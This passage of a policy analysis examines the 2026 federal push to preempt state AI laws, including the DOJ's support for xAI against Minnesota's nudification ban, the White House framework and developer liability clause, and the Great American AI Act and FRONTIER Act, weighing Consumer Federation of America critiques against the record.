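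The Minnesota case has a clearer link to the order. In May 2026 Governor Tim Walz signed a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. xAI sued on July 29. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without joining it. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department invoked the December order, warned about national and economic security, and objected that the ban went beyond federal law. The ban would cover, for instance, an artificial image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department took no position on whether the judge should temporarily block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

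In early September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law. He found that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm and left the free speech question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He also wrote that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State," as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

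This filing is the best evidence for Bullock's warning about the carve-outs. The White House had said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children, so the department could deny that it is a child safety law. Yet the state based its case partly on an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days. In January, CFA had asked the same department to act against xAI over such material.

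### The list, the money and the FTC

Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for listing onerous laws, and the list had still not appeared around May, when Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) for its clients. The FCC's 90 days do not begin until Commerce publishes the list.

NTIA also postponed the broadband notice. Its head, Arielle Roth, said on March 6 that the agency needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). At the June hearing where Matsui objected, Roth said there was "no final decision" on tying the money to AI laws and that the result would comply with the law (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).

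In September 2026 NTIA directed part of the money to a new round of bids for homes and businesses that still lacked service. It put off guidance on other uses until it knew what this would cost. The steps described in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) could take up to 277 days, which would run into June 2027. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that at the end of September three Democratic senators, the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, and the independent Angus King were pressing for an answer.

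So the delay has affected every state, including those with no AI law that anyone calls onerous. It also has causes besides AI, since NTIA had withdrawn its approval of non-deployment spending in June 2025, six months before the order. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that when California accepted its broadband grant in November 2026, the conditions it disputed concerned net neutrality and telephone carriers' duties.

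The FTC acted more than three months late and issued only a proposal, the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated July 1. The FTC argued that a company might steer its model away from accurate answers to comply with a law like Colorado's, and that this would deceive customers who reasonably expect accuracy, in violation of federal law. The FTC Act would then implicitly preempt state rules that require such steering.

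The commission also accepted that a company might avoid deception by telling customers truthfully what its model aims to do. That weakens the argument, because a company that can disclose its methods may be able to obey both laws. Bullock had raised the same difficulty in December, and added that Colorado's original law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. Winters's former employer EPIC (2026) told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed, and objected that the proposal would have the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

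### Whether "unworkable" and "intimidate" have held up

Winters's description of the executive order as "unworkable" has held up fairly well. Commerce, NTIA and the FTC all missed their deadlines, and neither the Colorado order nor the Minnesota ruling found a state AI law invalid. But the executive order could still work, because the Colorado and Minnesota cases left the constitutional questions open and NTIA can still attach an AI condition to the broadband money.

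The order's text supports Winters's claim that it was meant to intimidate states. An offer to release grant money if a state promises not to enforce its own law is meant to change what the state does. Evidence that the order had this effect is harder to find. Six months after the signing, state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Legislators had moved away from broad laws on bias toward narrower ones, but governors' vetoes had already pushed them in that direction.

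Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said "we're pretty independent." Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But Illinois is a large Democratic state, and Bullock had expected the threat to work mainly on smaller Republican ones. No count of bills would include those that cautious legislators in those states never introduced. The White House also put direct pressure on lawmakers in Utah and Florida.

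## Winters's objections to the federal proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative recommendations that the December order had called for, and Winters published his reaction the same day. In June, two House members released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, and Winters rejected it within a day.

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a four-page list of recommendations, mostly on subjects other than preemption, such as electricity prices, copyright and job training. In the last part, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard." It recommends that Congress rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new agency to write AI rules.

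States could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and important to foreign policy. They also could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." They would keep their zoning powers over data centers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their "laws of general applicability," including those that protect children and consumers.

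The White House's example of a child safety law that states could keep is a ban on child sexual abuse material, which applies whether or not AI is involved. A law that makes chatbot companies plan for suicidal teenage users is harder to fit into the carve-out because it applies only to AI. The December order had told the president's advisers to spare child safety laws, without requiring that those laws also apply outside AI. The carve-out therefore seems to have shrunk, though the wording is loose enough for a lawyer to argue otherwise.

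Winters found almost no detail in the White House's legislative vision for AI. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* praised the same document's "clear instructions" to Congress and linked them to the technological race with China.

### Winters's reaction

In *Quick React*, a post for the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) newsletter, Winters (2026) welcomed the call for stronger law enforcement against AI impersonation scams and the support for limits on using minors' data to train models or target advertising. But he wanted funding for the Justice Department, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state attorneys general to carry out these promises. In *CFA Comment on White House National AI Policy Framework* (2026), he complained that all the administration had done to consumer protection agencies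 so far was "cut and hamstring" them.

The framework proposes grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI, but no funding for enforcement. Winters was, if anything, generous to the framework on minors' data. The White House asked Congress only to affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI, while CFA wants limits on data collection for people of every age.

Winters called the undue burden test "unworkable and ridiculous" without explaining why. Courts already apply a burden test in *Pike* cases, so such a test can work. But the White House did not say what makes a burden undue, who would decide, or whether a law's local benefits would count, as they do under *Pike*. A legislator drafting a notice rule for landlords could not tell whether the rule would be preempted. Congress could fix much of this with a definition, so the objection is sound against the framework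 as published but not against every bill that might follow from it.

### The carve-outs, Utah and Florida

Winters also told readers not to believe claims of meaningful exemptions for child safety. He wrote that these claims were "either written in a tricky way or a flat out lie, so far." He cited leaked stories in which, by his account, White House adviser David Sacks had directly called lawmakers in Utah and Florida to try to kill child safety bills. Sacks had earlier said of child safety laws, "We're not pushing back on that."

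The reporting confirms the pressure but not the calls from Sacks. In a February 12 letter obtained by Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, HB 286, and considered the bill "unfixable." White House officials also spoke several times with the sponsor, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, and urged him to drop it. Axios did not identify Sacks as one of those officials. Winters linked to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which blames Sacks for the campaign but does not report that he called anyone.

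HB 286 was partly a child safety bill, but most of it followed California's SB 53. It would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write and publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fiefia added a requirement for a second plan, also written by the company, covering serious harm to minors from chatbots with at least a million monthly users.

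Deseret News (2026) reported that Fiefia had introduced two child-focused AI bills that session, and the White House named only HB 286 in its letter. This somewhat supports a White House official's statement to NPR (2026) that the administration had never told a state it could not pass child safety measures. Yet if officials had objected only to the rules on catastrophic risk, they could have asked Fiefia to remove them. According to Axios' source, they said no change would satisfy them. The bill never came to a vote, and Melissa McKay of Utah's Child First Policy Center blamed the letter, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

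The White House probably made less difference in Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that included parental controls, and the state Senate passed it almost unanimously in March. House Speaker Daniel Perez then refused to take it up. The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* confirms that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill, but a source close to the House leadership said Perez already opposed it because he wanted the federal government to lead.

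"A flat out lie" is too strong for this record, but the Utah episode is a good reason to distrust a carve-out that depends on how the administration chooses to classify a bill. Fifty Republican state lawmakers also wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing states to abandon AI legislation.

### The developer liability clause and a voice-cloning scam

Winters called the clause on third parties' conduct "a MASSIVE red flag." Suppose a scammer uploads thirty seconds of a man's voice to a cloning service, uses the cloned voice to call his grandmother, and persuades her to send $8,000 for bail. The company that built the model also runs the service, and it never checked whether the man had agreed to have his voice cloned.

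| Whom the state could pursue | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| The scammer | Yes, for fraud | Yes, for fraud |
| The developer, for selling a cloning tool without a consent check | Yes, if state law requires such safeguards | Probably not, if the penalty depends on the scam |
| The developer, if it had falsely advertised a consent check | Yes, for deceiving customers | Probably yes, because the false claim is its own conduct |
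| A different company, if it ran the service on the developer's model | Yes, if state law requires such safeguards | Unclear, because the clause mentions only developers |

The second row matters most to Winters. The scammer may be abroad or using a false name, so the developer may be the only party the state can find. Winters wrote that penalizing developers was "one of the only ways" anyone would enforce the law against AI scams and deepfakes. He overstates this somewhat, because the clause would restrict only the states, and federal agencies could still act. It is unclear whether "penalize" would cover a lawsuit by the grandmother to recover her money.

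The White House gave no specific argument for the clause, though in its section on children it warned Congress against "open-ended liability" that could cause "excessive litigation." A developer could argue that the same voice model might help someone who has lost the ability to speak, and that its maker cannot know what every customer will do with a recording. If the company were liable for each customer's crimes, it might withdraw the product, or only the richest companies might risk selling one. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download cannot even see how people use it.

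These are good reasons not to make developers pay for every scam. But the clause would give a company that skipped the consent check the same protection as one that ran it. Congress could instead protect only developers that had taken reasonable precautions, which would address most of the industry's concern and still let the state sue the company in the example.

The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) would go much further toward liability, at least for chatbots. Its model bill for legislators, *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), treats a chatbot as a product whose maker is liable for the harm it causes, like a charger that starts a fire. That comparison fits a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm better than it fits the cloning service, because a faulty charger can cause harm without a criminal misusing it.

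### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages (Roll Call, 2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers of the most advanced models would have to disclose information about them, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the draft would create a system of independent verification organizations. DLA Piper's *US Federal* adds that outside audits would be mandatory and that companies could face civil penalties.

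In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, though they could still regulate deployment, meaning how companies and others use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said in a Q&A that the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would also raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would help oversee developers, from $15 million to $100 million.

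Supporters presented this as a fair exchange. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems." Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the draft would set one national standard for building models while letting states protect children. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called it an encouraging first step but conceded that it would not address every issue families face.

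In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), Winters said the bill would create a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" and let AI companies do as they liked "with impunity," while often stopping states from protecting their residents. He urged Congress to drop the bill rather than support or amend it, and to advance legislation on privacy, AI-generated scams, liability for dangerous chatbots, surveillance pricing and data centers instead.

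"Impunity" is hard to reconcile with the draft's mandatory audits and civil penalties. Winters's argument about the draft's scope is stronger. Its rules for developers dealt mainly with severe risks from the most powerful models, so they would do little for a tenant charged more because of a pricing algorithm or for the grandmother in the scam. Amending the preemption clause would not change that, which may be why he preferred separate bills, although he did not say so. But those bills also need votes, and CFA had long sought the first item on his list, a privacy law, without success.

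Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, favored amending the draft bill. He considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

### A floor but not a ceiling

Two weeks after Winters's statement, CFA joined over 130 organizations in a letter against the draft. According to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories thought some provisions were worthwhile, including the transparency rules, but said Congress should pass them without preemption. They asked for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on and rejected "a ceiling that ties their hands." They said Congress should displace state laws only when it offered "far stronger protections" in each area.

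The letter is more conciliatory than Winters's own statement. It also gives CFA's position on whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state AI laws, a question Winters had left open in June 2025.

Its main legal argument is about the line between development and deployment. The signatories wrote that if a state bars an AI system from helping anyone build a bioweapon, the company can comply only by changing how it trains the model. They called filters added afterward a thin last line of defense. Almost any rule about how an AI system behaves could therefore count as a rule about development. They feared the threat of lawsuits as much as the rulings, because an attorney general with a small budget might not risk years of litigation against a very rich company.

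The bioweapon example is persuasive, but "almost any rule" goes too far. A state can forbid a lender to use a model that discriminates, and the lender can obey by buying a different one. The letter also cites laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require self-driving cars to meet safety conditions before operating. Those look like deployment rules, which the draft's supporters said states could keep. A carmaker might still argue otherwise in court, so the fear of litigation is more convincing than the claim that the distinction is meaningless.

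### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The sponsors rewrote the bill over the next seven weeks and on July 23 introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. According to Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases, the sponsors left intact state powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

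Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft but offered to help improve it, endorsed the July bill. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a further revision that turned the preemption clause into a floor. She had not published the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

These changes are evidence against Winters's advice not to amend. Within six months, the sponsors had moved from proposing a three-year ban on state rules for AI development to proposing roughly the kind of floor that CFA and its allies had requested. Outright opposition may have contributed to this shift, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the groups that negotiated. Winters appears not to have commented publicly on the FRONTIER Act.

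The House had not passed the bill when Democrats won a majority there in November's midterm elections. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) pointed out that new AI legislation would also have to survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation. Trump would find it difficult to sign a federal floor, which would allow stricter state laws, after attacking such laws for a year.

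A federal floor would also give the industry much less than it wanted. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described a December 1 discussion in which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that companies needed a harmonized national approach. With a floor, companies would still have to check each state for stricter rules. Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Few states would then have much reason to go further, and companies might get most of the uniformity they want, though at California's level of regulation or above. Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session.

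The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) spent the fall promoting its own program. *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, which CFA published on September 22, focuses on harms people already face, under headings such as privacy, fairness and affordability. Eight days later, CFA published a coalition letter asking Congress to hold companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud, which is nearly the opposite of the White House's liability clause. On November 10, after the midterms, CFA promoted an agenda titled *Blueprint for a Consumer-First Congress*. It had listed a report with the same title in June. On November 18, it released a toolkit to help local governments protect residents from AI harms. A new moratorium could override local rules too, as the House's 2025 text would have done.
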